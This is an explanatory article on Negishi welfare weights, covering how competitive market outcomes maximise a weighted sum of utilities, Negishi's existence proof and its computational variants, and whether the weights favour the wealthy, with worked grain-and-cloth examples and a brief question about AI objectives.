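# Negishi welfare weights and AI objectives that replicate market outcomes

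## What does it mean to weight people's utilities?

Negishi welfare weights are numbers that let an economist describe a market outcome as if one planner had chosen it for everybody. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive market reaches the allocation that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, where each person's weight is one divided by the extra utility that person gets from one more unit of money. Richer people usually get less utility from an extra unit, so they usually carry more weight when utilities are measured on a common scale. Economists later built such weights into models of climate policy, and they also matter when someone wants an AI system to serve many people at once and takes market outcomes as the standard.

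### Utility and the value of one more dollar

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome for a person, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists mostly infer these numbers from choices, which reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, explains that if one function describes a person's preferences over income, so does every other function that keeps the same order, and the size of the gap between two outcomes carries no information. Economists call such a function ordinal. With a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful, so one can compare the gain from one change with the gain from another. Adding up everyone's utility with equal weight requires cardinal utility and a scale common to all people, and economists still dispute whether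 anyone can supply that scale.

Marginal utility is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of something, such as income. Economists usually assume that the marginal utility of income falls as income rises, because people spend their first thousand dollars a year on necessities such as food and their hundredth thousand on things they need less, such as a better holiday.

In 1738, Bernoulli argued that the value of a gain depends on how much a person already has. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954), the English translation of his Latin paper, gives the example of a lottery ticket that pays twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought a very poor man would do well to sell the ticket for nine thousand ducats and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, because the money is worth different amounts to them. He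 proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth. Someone with half the fortune then gets twice the utility from the same ducat, and utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats but needs two thousand more to buy his freedom, and who may value a gain more highly than a poorer man who is free.

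The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), measures how fast marginal utility declines as income rises. When income rises by one percent, marginal utility falls by about η percent. Bernoulli's rule is the case η = 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* estimates η at between 1.19 and 1.34, using six surveys of self-reported happiness from over fifty countries between 1972 and 2005. At those values, doubling a person's income cuts the value of an extra dollar to between 40 and 44 percent of its previous level. The agreement among six very different surveys is impressive, but all the estimates depend on the assumption that people use a happiness scale evenly and in the same way as each other. *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023), a meta-analysis of the many attempts to measure η, still found considerable uncertainty.

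Hammitt's doubt goes beyond the size of η. Many economists use people's caution about gambles to infer that marginal utility falls with income: a person who prefers a sure fifty dollars to an even chance of a hundred or nothing seems to get less from the second fifty than from the first. Hammitt calls this inference logically flawed. Choices between gambles and sure amounts show only how the person ranks them, and the same ranking fits many accounts of how much better off each amount makes the person. The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome add the assumption that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, so caution about money must come from each extra dollar adding less wellbeing. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody can verify it by observing choices. Falling marginal utility is therefore best treated as a very plausible premise, and any exact rate of decline as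 partly a judgement.

### Endowments, equilibrium and efficiency

A person's endowment is what they own before any trade, which may include land, goods, shares in firms and their own working time. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation (a list of who ends up with what) such that everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at those prices and supply equals demand in every market. Any firms also maximise their profits at those prices. Only the ratios between prices matter. Börgers's (2021) lecture notes on general equilibrium, *Econ 603*, show that multiplying every price by the same number leaves every budget, and so every choice, unchanged.

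In a small example economy, Ada owns 90 sacks of grain and 60 rolls of cloth, and Ben owns 10 sacks and 40 rolls. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their grain plus the logarithm of their cloth. Ada and Ben each stand for thousands of identical people, so nobody can move the price alone. Ben is short of grain and would initially give up to four rolls of cloth per sack, while Ada would accept as little as two thirds of a roll. The market clears when one sack costs one roll. Ada sells 15 sacks for 15 rolls, which leaves her with 75 of each good and Ben with 25 of each, and both are better off.

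At that point the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The starting position was not efficient, since both people gained by trading. In this economy an allocation is efficient exactly when each person holds equal amounts of grain and cloth and no goods go to waste, so splits of 75 and 25, 50 and 50, and 99 and 1 are all efficient.

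Efficiency is therefore a weak test. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if nothing could make the dictator better off and no slave could gain except at someone else's expense. Starvation can also be efficient if relieving it requires taking something from people who would have survived anyway. Hammond treats efficiency as necessary for an acceptable outcome but plainly not sufficient. Even the claim that it is necessary depends on accepting people's own preferences as the measure of their good, which governments refuse to do when they ban narcotics or make children go to school.

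### The planner's problem

To choose among efficient outcomes, one has to set some people's gains against other people's losses. A social welfare function does this by turning everyone's utilities into one number. The commonest kind is a weighted sum. Imagine a planner who knows every utility function and can hand out all the resources directly. The planner attaches a welfare weight aᵢ to each person i and chooses, from all the allocations that the available resources permit, the one that makes

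a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

as large as possible. No such official exists. The planner is a calculating device, useful because the weights put the trade-off between persons in plain sight.

Suppose the planner takes over the 100 sacks and 100 rolls and gives Ada and Ben equal weights. With logarithmic utility, one more sack adds about 1/x to the utility of a person who has x sacks, so the planner gives each person 50 of both goods. Now let Ada's weight be four times Ben's. At the even split, moving a little grain to Ada adds four times as much to the weighted sum as it takes away, so the planner keeps moving goods to her. Her marginal utility falls as her holdings grow, and his rises as his shrink. The planner stops when Ada has 80 of each good and Ben has 20, because four times 1/80 equals 1/20. As Ben's weight shrinks towards zero, nearly everything goes to Ada.

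Every one of these outcomes is Pareto efficient, because if the planner could still make Ben better off at no cost to Ada, the weighted sum would not be at its maximum. Changing the weights therefore moves the planner along the set of efficient outcomes. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no decision, so n weights amount to only n − 1 independent choices. Hammond gives the same number, n − 1, as the typical number of degrees of freedom in the efficient set of an economy with n people. For Ada and Ben, that set is a line, and the ratio of their weights determines a point on it.

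The correspondence between efficient outcomes and outcomes that maximise a weighted sum of utilities can fail when a weight is zero. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, give an example with two people, one of whom has all the weight. If several outcomes are equally good for that person, the planner may choose one that could be improved for the other person without making the first worse off. Requiring positive weights for everyone prevents this, but it also excludes some efficient outcomes at the extremes. To restore the correspondence, Che and colleagues have the planner maximise one weighted sum, then maximise a new sum among the outcomes that tie for first place, and so on, ending with a round in which everyone's weight is positive. An outcome is efficient if and only if some such sequence selects it.

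This result requires that the set of utility combinations open to the group be closed and convex (roughly, a blend of any two attainable combinations must also be attainable). The rounds are unnecessary in an economy of pure exchange like Ada and Ben's, where utilities are concave (each extra unit adds no more than the one before) and more is always better. The efficient outcomes there are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights.

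### The two welfare theorems

By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem's only explicit condition on preferences is that, for any bundle, people would prefer some slightly different one. Hammond notes that a weaker result holds without this condition, since no alternative to an equilibrium could make everybody better off at once. Börgers cautions that the theorem's unstated assumptions are the demanding ones. Everyone must take prices as given, which excludes monopolies. Nobody's consumption or production may affect others except through prices, which excludes pollution. There must also be a market for everything that matters to people.

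Even when these conditions hold, the theorem does not establish whether the outcome is fair. Ada and Ben ended up with 75 and 25 because Ada began with three quarters of the wealth at equilibrium prices, and trade alone does not correct an unjust starting point.

The second welfare theorem is a partial converse of the first. It says that any Pareto-efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium after suitable lump-sum transfers, which are payments from one person to another that do not depend on anyone's behaviour. Suppose Ada gives Ben 50 sacks of grain before they trade. She now has 40 sacks and 60 rolls, and he has 60 sacks and 40 rolls. At a price of one roll per sack, she trades ten of her rolls for ten of his sacks, and they each finish with 50 sacks and 50 rolls.

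This theorem needs much stronger conditions. Preferences must be continuous and convex. Production possibilities must be convex too, which excludes increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The version Börgers proves also assumes that every consumer needs some of every good to survive. He calls this assumption "embarrassingly strong", since he is a vegetarian and survives without pork. Che and colleagues prove a version without it for utility functions made up of straight-line pieces. Hammond adds that even with the right transfers, the economy may have several possible equilibria, and the one the planner wanted could be unstable.

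Putting the theorem into practice is even harder. Income taxes, sales taxes and social security payments all depend on what people earn or buy, so Börgers counts none of them as lump-sum. A government would also need to know which allocation it is aiming for and what each person must pay or receive to reach it. The theorem shows that efficiency and distribution can be separated in principle, but it is little help to a government trying to separate them.

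### A weight on utility and a weight on a dollar

Arguments about "weights" often go wrong because the word has two uses. The welfare weight aᵢ multiplies a person's utility. A different number multiplies a person's money: the amount by which the planner's sum rises when that person receives one more dollar. For small changes the two are connected by a simple product:

weight on a dollar to person i = aᵢ × marginal utility of income of person i.

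If a woman has an income of $100,000, a man has an income of $20,000, and both have logarithmic utility, his marginal utility of income is five times hers. A planner who gives their utilities equal weight therefore values an extra dollar for him five times as much as an extra dollar for her. To value the extra dollar equally, the planner must make weight times marginal utility the same for both people, which means giving her utility five times as much weight as his.

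This choice can change whether a project counts as a gain or a loss. A project that brings her $300 and costs him $100 is a net gain of $200 in dollars. In utility, it adds about 0.003 for her and takes about 0.005 from him, which is a net loss at equal weights. Standard benefit-cost analysis, which governments use to compare a policy's gains and losses in money, counts every dollar equally. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) treats this as a bias against people on lower incomes.

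The term "utility-weights" adds to the confusion, because Acland and Greenberg's *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* uses it for weights on dollars. These weights correct willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something, because an extra dollar is worth less to the rich. Acland and Greenberg keep them separate from any additional weight that expresses special moral concern for the poor, and they regard the correction as a technical matter. Hammitt disagrees, because he argues that behaviour cannot settle how marginal utility declines.

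Prioritarians hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone worse off. They apply a function g, which flattens out as utility rises, to each person's utility and add up the results. Hammitt shows that the weight on a person's dollar is then their marginal utility of income multiplied by the slope of g at their level of wellbeing, so a poorer person's dollar gets extra weight from both factors.

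Weights on utilities and weights on dollars coincide in the special case where everybody's utility consists of their money plus some value for the other goods they consume, because an extra dollar then adds one unit of utility for everyone, rich or poor. Börgers proves that an allocation in such an economy is efficient exactly when it maximises the plain sum of utilities. Much applied economics adds up gains in this way. The assumption does little harm for small purchases, but it fails badly when people differ greatly in income, because it rules out Bernoulli's starting point that an extra dollar adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one.

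The market in the grain and cloth economy produced a split of 75 and 25. That split is efficient, so a planner with the right pair of weights would have chosen it too. Which weights would lead a planner to choose the market outcome, and should an AI that serves many people use them?

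## Why does a competitive market maximise a weighted sum of utilities?

A planner who gave Ada's utility three times the weight of Ben's would split the grain and cloth 75 to 25, as the market did. Three to one is the ratio of their wealth at the market price. It is also the ratio of Ben's marginal utility of income to Ada's, because Ben, with a third of her goods, gains three times as much utility from an extra dollar. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that weights inversely proportional to each person's marginal utility of income reproduce the market outcome for any number of people, goods and firms.

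### Deriving the weights

A smaller version of the economy simplifies the arithmetic. Ada now owns 4 sacks of grain and 2 rolls of cloth, and Ben owns 2 rolls of cloth and no grain. Each person's utility is half the logarithm of their grain plus half the logarithm of their cloth. With this utility, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, people spend half their income on each good, whatever the prices. Total spending on grain therefore equals total spending on cloth, and since there are 4 sacks and 4 rolls, a sack and a roll must have the same price. We can set that price at one dollar. Ada's endowment is then worth $6 and Ben's $2, so Ada buys 3 of each good and Ben buys 1 of each.

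A shopper who has found the best affordable bundle cannot gain by moving a dollar from one good to another. The last dollar must therefore add the same utility wherever it goes, and that amount is the person's marginal utility of income, written λᵢ (lambda) for person i. With pⱼ for the price of good j,

marginal utility of good j to person i = λᵢ × pⱼ.

An extra sack adds 0.5/3, or 1/6, to Ada's utility and 0.5/1, or 1/2, to Ben's. A sack costs a dollar, so these are also their marginal utilities of income.

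The planner faces no budgets, only a limited stock of goods, and stops moving goods between people when no move would raise the weighted sum. At that point

aᵢ × marginal utility of good j to person i = qⱼ

for everyone who consumes some of the good. The number qⱼ is the good's shadow price, the amount by which the planner's sum would rise if one more unit of the good turned up.

Substituting the shopper's condition into the planner's gives aᵢ × λᵢ × pⱼ = qⱼ. Neither price varies from person to person, so aᵢ × λᵢ must be the same for everybody, which happens exactly when each weight is proportional to 1/λᵢ. Ada's weight is 6 and Ben's is 2, or 0.75 and 0.25 after scaling them to add up to one. With those weights, another sack is worth 0.125 to the planner whether it goes to Ada (0.75 × 1/6) or Ben (0.25 × 1/2). Another roll of cloth gives the same figure, so the two shadow prices have the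 same ratio as the two market prices. When somebody buys none of a good, both conditions become inequalities (the good is worth no more to that person than it costs), and the same weights still make the two conditions agree.

The argument so far shows only that no small change would raise the planner's sum. If utilities are concave, no large change would raise it either. Dividing a person's utility by λᵢ, the utility they get from an extra dollar, converts it to dollars. With concave utility, the bundle a person buys in equilibrium maximises their utility in dollars minus the bundle's cost, even compared with bundles they can't afford. Summed over everyone, the equilibrium therefore maximises total utility in dollars minus total cost. All allocations that use up the same stock of goods have the same total cost, so the equilibrium also has the largest total utility in dollars among them. That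 total is the weighted sum with weights 1/λᵢ.

In the example, the sum is 6 times Ada's utility plus 2 times Ben's. It is 6.59 at the market outcome, compared with 5.55 under an even split and 6.13 if Ada gets 3.5 of each good and Ben gets 0.5. The same argument covers firms, because a firm that maximises profit at market prices is maximising the value of its output less the value of its inputs.

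Nobody in the market knows or uses these weights. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe competitive markets as "computing" an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of utilities. The description fits if the weights are counted as part of the output. They depend on the equilibrium prices, and so on what everyone owns and wants. They also depend on the units of utility. If someone doubles all of Ben's utility numbers, his λ doubles, his weight halves, and the planner's choice stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

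### Negishi's proof that an equilibrium exists

Negishi derived the weights while proving that market-clearing prices exist. Léon Walras, who wrote the founding work of general equilibrium theory in 1874, had supported his belief in such prices with little more than a count of equations and unknowns. Rigorous general proofs came in the 1950s. HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces them from Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, and independently Lionel McKenzie, in 1954 through several later versions. These proofs rely on fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that a suitable rule for transforming a list of numbers leaves at least one list unchanged. Negishi offered another proof, "putting emphasis on the welfare aspect" of equilibrium.

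In the simplest of the earlier proofs, the list consists of prices. HET Website gives the rule:

new price of good j = (pⱼ + excess demand for j, if positive) / (1 + the sum of all positive excess demands).

One price-adjustment rule raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply, then rescales all prices so that they add up to one. If the rule leaves prices unchanged, every market clears. Throughout this process every consumer stays within budget, but supply and demand may not match. In Negishi's process, a planner allocates the goods, so supply and demand always match, but consumers may spend more or less than their income. His rule adjusts the weights on people's utilities until every budget balances.

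The proof requires conditions close to those of the second welfare theorem. Each person's utility must be continuous, increasing and concave, or it must be possible to make it concave by changing the utility numbers without changing their order. Production must have non-increasing returns to scale. Firms can always do nothing, cannot produce something from nothing, and cannot reverse a production process. Every person starts with a positive amount of every good and may also receive profits from shares in firms.

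Negishi proves in Theorem 1 that a planner maximising a weighted sum of utilities has a best allocation for every possible set of weights. A maximum exists because the sum varies continuously with the allocation, and the allocations that limited resources permit form a closed and bounded set.

In Theorem 2, Negishi derives prices from that maximum using the Kuhn-Tucker theorem, the standard tool for maximising under constraints. Kuhn-Tucker assigns each constraint a penalty for breaking it, and the penalty for using more of a good than is available is the good's shadow price. This gives the planner's condition above and a matching condition for firms. Any good left over has a price of zero.

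Theorem 3 does the same for individual shoppers and firms. A shopper's only constraint is the budget, and its Lagrange multiplier is the marginal utility of income. Negishi can then compare the planner's problem with the shopper's line by line, because both are written in the same form.

The comparison gives Theorem 4. At the planner's best allocation, whatever the weights, supply matches demand and each firm maximises its profit at the shadow prices. These are two of the three requirements of a competitive equilibrium. The allocation may fail the third, that each consumer has the best bundle they can afford. If the planner gives Ada half of everything in the small economy, she receives goods worth $4 while owning goods worth $6. That allocation is efficient, but it is an equilibrium only if Ada first pays Ben $2.

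### Finding weights that balance every budget

Theorem 5, that an equilibrium exists, therefore comes down to finding weights at which everyone's bundle costs exactly what they earn. Negishi's rule raises the weight of anyone whose bundle costs less than their income and lowers the weight of anyone who overspends:

raw weight of i = the larger of 0 and aᵢ + (income of i − cost of i's bundle) / C.

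Dividing each raw weight by the sum of the raw weights makes the new weights add up to one. The constant C is larger than the sum of everyone's absolute budget gaps at any allocation and prices in the problem, so the adjustments cannot reduce all the weights to zero at once, which would make the division impossible.

The full rule takes weights, an allocation and prices, and computes new ones. It computes the new weights from the old allocation and prices, and the planner's best allocation and shadow prices from the old weights. The planner may have several equally good allocations, so the rule can return a set of answers. Negishi therefore used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers set-valued rules. It requires that the set of answers always be convex and non-empty, and that if a sequence of inputs and their answers both converge, the limit of the answers be an answer for the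 limit of the inputs. These conditions hold under Negishi's assumptions, so there is some combination of weights, allocation and prices for which the rule can return that same combination.

Nobody can have a weight of zero at such a point, because a person with zero weight would receive a bundle that costs nothing and have their whole income left over, so the rule would raise their weight. When all the weights are positive, the rule can leave them unchanged only if everyone's budget gap has the same sign, since a surplus for one person and a deficit for another would push their weights in opposite directions. But the gaps add up to zero, because the total value of consumption at the shadow prices equals the total value of what people own plus profits, so every gap must be zero. Each person's bundle then costs exactly their income and meets the shopper's condition, with a marginal utility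 of income equal to one over their weight.

To apply the rule to the small economy, we make prices add up to one, so a sack and a roll each cost 0.5. Ada's endowment is then worth 3 and Ben's is worth 1. A planner who gives Ada the weight a and Ben 1 − a allocates Ada the fraction a of everything, which is 4a of each good and costs 4a. We set C to 10, which is large enough here because the budget gaps can't add up to more than 8 as long as nobody's bundle exceeds the economy's stock.

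| Round | Ada's weight | Her amount of each good | Cost of her bundle | Income left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 2.784 | 2.784 | 0.216 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Ben's gap is always equal in size and opposite in sign to Ada's, so his weight falls by as much as hers rises. Each round closes two fifths of the remaining distance, and after ten rounds Ada's weight is about 0.7485.

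Ben owns no grain and a logarithm has no finite value at zero, so the example doesn't strictly meet Negishi's assumptions, but neither departure matters here. Positive endowments serve only to guarantee everyone a positive income, and Ben's two rolls of cloth give him one whenever cloth has a positive price. Kodaira (小平), in *一般均衡モデルの根岸表現と存在証明*, a Japanese exposition with its own proof of the theorem, assumes only that one consumer owns some of every good and that everybody else owns something.

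Kodaira also uses a slightly different adjustment, which raises the weights of people with money left over and lets the rescaling lower everyone else's. With a step of one tenth, Ada's weight would go from 0.5 to 0.545, 0.580 and 0.607, moving more slowly towards the same 0.75. For two people, Kodaira uses a picture instead of the fixed-point theorem. If Ada's weight is close to zero, she receives almost nothing and has income left over, and if it is close to one, she receives almost everything and overspends. Her budget gap changes continuously in between, so it must cross zero. In the example the gap is 3 − 4a, a straight line that crosses zero at a = 0.75.

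### From a proof to a way of computing equilibria

Negishi proved that his rule has a fixed point, but he did not claim that applying it repeatedly from another starting point would lead there. Economists nevertheless used the idea to calculate equilibria, because it replaces a search over prices with a series of maximisation problems, which computers solve well. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), which studies the weights in climate models, attributes the weights' appeal to this convenience in finding an efficient equilibrium.

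Searching over weights instead of prices can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) notes that a search over prices has one unknown per good, while a search over weights has one per consumer. Economic models usually have far more goods than consumers, particularly when the same good delivered in a different year counts as a different good. Under the paper's assumptions, each set of weights leads to exactly one equilibrium, and many different endowments lead to the same weights. Ada would get the weight 0.75 whether she started with 4 sacks and 2 rolls, with 3 of each, or with 2 sacks and 4 rolls, as long as Ben owned the rest. However, an economy can have several equilibria, each with its own weights.

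*Pure exchange model solved with EMP, SJM, and CGE* (2009), a short program distributed with the GAMS optimisation software, applies the method to three people and three goods. The utilities are Cobb-Douglas, so each person's Negishi weight is their income. The program first tries to solve everything in one maximisation, treating incomes as unknowns alongside quantities, and labels the answer "WRONG". If the solver can choose the weights as well as the allocation, it picks whichever weights make the sum largest. In the small economy of Ada and Ben, the weighted sum of utilities is 0.69 at equal weights, 0.82 at the market weights and 1.39 when one person has all the weight and all the goods, so the solver would give everything to one of them. The weights have to come from the budgets, and maximising over the weights does not ensure that the budgets hold.

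Thomas Rutherford's procedure, sequential joint maximisation, avoids this by alternating between two steps. It first fixes the weights and solves the planner's problem. It then uses the shadow prices to value each person's endowment, and moves each weight nine tenths of the way to that value. It repeats both steps until the weights stop changing, for at most thirty rounds. In the small economy, Ada's weight would go from 0.5 to 0.725, then 0.7475, then 0.74975. If each weight moved all the way instead, Ada's would reach 0.75 in one round. This is specific to the example, where Ada and Ben have the same tastes, so neither the relative price nor Ada's share of the economy's wealth depends on the weights.

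When people's tastes differ, changing the welfare weights changes prices, and the new prices change the weights in turn. Suppose Ada cares three times as much about grain as about cloth, Ben cares three times as much about cloth, and they own the same goods as before. At equal weights, a sack of grain and a roll of cloth still have the same price, and Ada's endowment is worth three quarters of the total, so her weight rises to 0.75. This shifts the planner's allocation towards what she likes. Grain becomes more expensive, and since she owns all of it, her share of the wealth rises to 0.8125, which becomes her next weight. The following round gives 0.828, and the series settles at five sixths, with a sack costing two rolls. Ada's endowment is then worth ten rolls and Ben's two. Her final weight is 0.83, compared with 0.75 in the first version, because the goods she owns have become more valuable.

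The procedure can also fail to converge. In an extreme case, Ada owns all the grain but wants only cloth, and Ben owns all the cloth but wants only grain. The price of grain, and therefore Ada's income, depends on Ben's weight. If each step moves the weights the full distance to their new values, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.7, then switch back, forever. If each step covers only nine tenths of that distance, the weights converge to one half each, overshooting a little less each time.

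Ermoliev, Fischer and Norkin (1996), in *On Convergence of the Sequential Joint Maximization Method for Applied Equilibrium Problems*, call Rutherford's procedure a heuristic, meaning that people used it because it worked in practice, without a proof that it must. It had worked well in complex, multi-period models of international environmental policy. They examined when it converges, using Cobb-Douglas utilities because these show the procedure's main features in the simplest setting.

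### How hard is the search for weights?

The search for weights would be unnecessary if incomes did not depend on prices. Suppose Ada came to the market with $6 in cash and Ben with $2, and somebody else owned all the goods. Their weights would then be known from the start, 6 and 2, and a single maximisation would give the market outcome. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found the general version of this shortcut, which applies when every buyer has a fixed budget and a utility that doubles when their bundle doubles. The equilibrium then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, with each logarithm multiplied by that buyer's budget. When people earn their incomes by selling things, however, the budgets depend on the prices, the prices depend on the allocation, and the allocation depends on the weights.

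Computer scientists have proved that breaking this circle is hard in general. Even computing an approximate market equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, is equally hard. The market result holds even for Leontief utilities, where people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

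Negishi's method finds an equilibrium by searching for the right welfare weights and solving a planner's problem for each set it tries. For given weights, the planner maximises a concave function over a convex set, which standard algorithms do quickly, so the difficulty must lie in the search for weights, which gets harder as the number of people grows. Consistent with this, when the number of people is small and fixed, a fast algorithm finds equilibria with Leontief utilities however many goods there are. Models that divide the world into a dozen regions are therefore easy to solve, but a model with a million separate people might not be.

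Mathematicians who accept only constructive proofs, which show how to find whatever they claim exists, make a more basic objection. The usual proofs of the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani rely on the fact that every bounded sequence contains a convergent subsequence, but this fact provides no method for finding the subsequence. Negishi's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it has the same gap. Algorithms such as Herbert Scarf's stop at a point that the rule barely moves, with no guarantee that a true fixed point lies nearby. HET Website reports that Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1962 that the existence of equilibrium implies Brouwer's theorem, as well as following from it, so even a cleverer proof of the general result could not avoid fixed-point theorems altogether.

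The objection is much weaker for practical modelling, because the method's errors are easy to interpret. In Kodaira's proof of the second welfare theorem, the lump-sum transfers that turn a planner's best allocation into an equilibrium are the budget gaps. Suppose the modeller stops after ten rounds, when Ada's weight is 0.7485 and her bundle costs about 0.2 percent less than her income. The result is the exact equilibrium of an economy in which Ada first gave Ben that small amount. It might not be close to an equilibrium of the original economy, however, if small transfers can cause large changes in prices.

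### Minimising over prices

The method can also be applied to prices. *Yquilibrium* (Goeree, 2023) starts from each person's indirect utility, the highest utility they can reach with a given income at given prices. It weights and adds these utilities, then looks for the prices that minimise the total. The value of all the goods at those prices must equal total income, since otherwise raising every price would lower the total without limit.

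Market prices minimise the sum of people's weighted utilities and the value of the stock of goods. If the price of grain rises by a cent, a person who buys three sacks loses about as much utility as they would from losing three cents of income. Negishi's weight for each person is one over their marginal utility of income, so multiplying the loss by this weight gives about three cents. A small rise in the price of grain therefore lowers the weighted total of utilities in proportion to the number of sacks people want to buy, and raises the value of the stock in proportion to the number of sacks that exist. At the minimum, the two effects cancel for every good, so demand equals supply.

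In the small economy the incomes are $6 and $2 and the weights are 6 and 2. Ignoring terms that do not depend on prices, the weighted total of utilities is −4 times the logarithm of the price of grain, minus 4 times the logarithm of the price of cloth. The 4 sacks of grain and 4 rolls of cloth must be worth $8 in total, so the two prices must add to $2. The weighted total is smallest when both prices are $1, which are the market prices. At $1.50 and $0.50 it is higher by 1.15.

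Goeree calls this the dual of Negishi's program. It uses the same weights but has fewer unknowns. With 100 consumers and 50 goods, the planner in Negishi's version must choose 5,000 quantities for each set of weights, while the dual has only 50 prices to find. One still has to search for the right weights, by solving for prices given the weights and then looking for weights at which everyone's purchases together match the stock of goods.

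The dual also has the advantage of not requiring concave utilities. Goeree gives an example with two people whose utilities are the amount of one good times the square root of the other. Doubling the bundle more than doubles these utilities, and the set of utility combinations the pair can reach is not convex. Maximising a weighted sum therefore does not pick out the efficient outcomes, but minimising over prices still gives the equilibrium. Negishi's method would work in this example if the utilities were replaced by their logarithms, since his assumptions allow a change of utility scale. The method does not work in another of Goeree's examples, based on work by Werner Fenchel, even though the people in it have convex preferences and an equilibrium exists.

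Goeree then combines the two programs. For each person, he takes the utility of the bundle they receive and subtracts the highest utility they could afford at the given prices. He multiplies each difference by a positive weight and calls the sum the economy's potential. If everyone's bundle costs exactly as much as what they own is worth, no difference can be above zero. The sum reaches zero only when each person has the best bundle they can afford, which makes the allocation an equilibrium. Any positive weights give the same answer, so he doesn't need to search for the right ones.

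This approach is elegant but still hard to compute. Prices and quantities are now both unknown, and the budget constraints multiply one by the other, so standard algorithms can't solve the problem quickly. *The Economy's Potential*, which develops the same approach, acknowledges that computing an equilibrium necessarily involves a system of fixed-point conditions. In Ada and Ben's economy, the potential reaches its maximum of zero when she gets 3 of each good and he gets 1, even if the two have equal weights. Their endowments now enter through the budget constraints, so the weights no longer need to reflect them.

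## In what sense do the weights favour the wealthy?

At the market outcome, Ada has three times Ben's wealth and three times his weight. The two ratios match because both have logarithmic utility. More generally, if everyone has the same utility function, with a constant elasticity of marginal utility η, then someone who consumes c dollars' worth of goods has a marginal utility proportional to c^(−η). Negishi's weight is one over marginal utility, so it is proportional to c^η. The table gives a richer person's weight as a multiple of a poorer person's.

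| η | Twice as rich | Ten times as rich | A hundred times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

With the estimates of η from happiness surveys, 1.19 to 1.34, someone ten times richer gets 15 to 22 times the weight.

These weights exactly cancel the usual reason for giving to the poor. Take two people who consume $100,000 and $10,000 a year, with η = 2. An extra dollar adds a hundred times as much utility for the poorer person, but the planner weights the richer person's utility a hundred times as heavily, so the dollar is worth the same to the planner whoever receives it. This holds at any η, because the weight c^η times the marginal utility c^(−η) is always one. DeLong (2003), in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, derives the weights from this equality, which must hold because the market outcome could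 not maximize the weighted sum if a tiny transfer in either direction raised it.

Larger transfers always lower the sum. With logarithmic utility, the two people have weights of 10 and 1. Moving $10,000 from the richer to the poorer lowers the richer person's weighted utility by 1.05 and raises the poorer person's by 0.69. Moving $5,000 the other way raises the richer person's by 0.49 and lowers the poorer person's by 0.69. The planner rejects both transfers. A planner with equal weights would approve the transfer to the poorer person, for a gain of 0.59. Negishi's weights therefore favour the existing distribution over a transfer in either direction.

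### Changing the units of utility

The table assumes that everyone has the same utility function and that utility numbers are comparable between people. The theorem needs neither assumption, because if we change the units of someone's utility, their weight adjusts to keep the outcome the same. In the smaller grain and cloth economy, multiplying Ben's utility by ten cuts his weight from 2 to 0.2, a thirtieth of Ada's, and dividing it by ten instead raises his weight to 20, more than three times hers. Dividing each person's utility by their marginal utility of income would even make everyone's weight equal.

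Other changes of scale have the same effect. People who maximise half the logarithm of grain plus half the logarithm of cloth make the same choices as people who maximise the square root of grain times cloth. On the square-root scale, an extra dollar adds half a unit to either Ada's or Ben's utility, so their weights are equal, as in the η = 0 row of the table. A planner adding up these utilities would rate the market outcome the same as any other split that gives each person as much grain as cloth, because the utilities always add up to 4. We cannot tell from what Ada and Ben buy which of the two scales measures how well off they are.

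Whatever scale is used to measure each person's utility, at the market outcome the planner values an extra dollar equally whoever receives it. *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals* recommends stating a planner's values this way, as weights on a marginal dollar, because ordinal utilities make it hard to understand how a planner trades people off against each other. The claim that equal weights on dollars favour the wealthy assumes that a dollar does more good for a poor person. Hardly anyone doubts this about a millionaire and a starving man, but it is a comparison between people that doesn't follow from the theorem.

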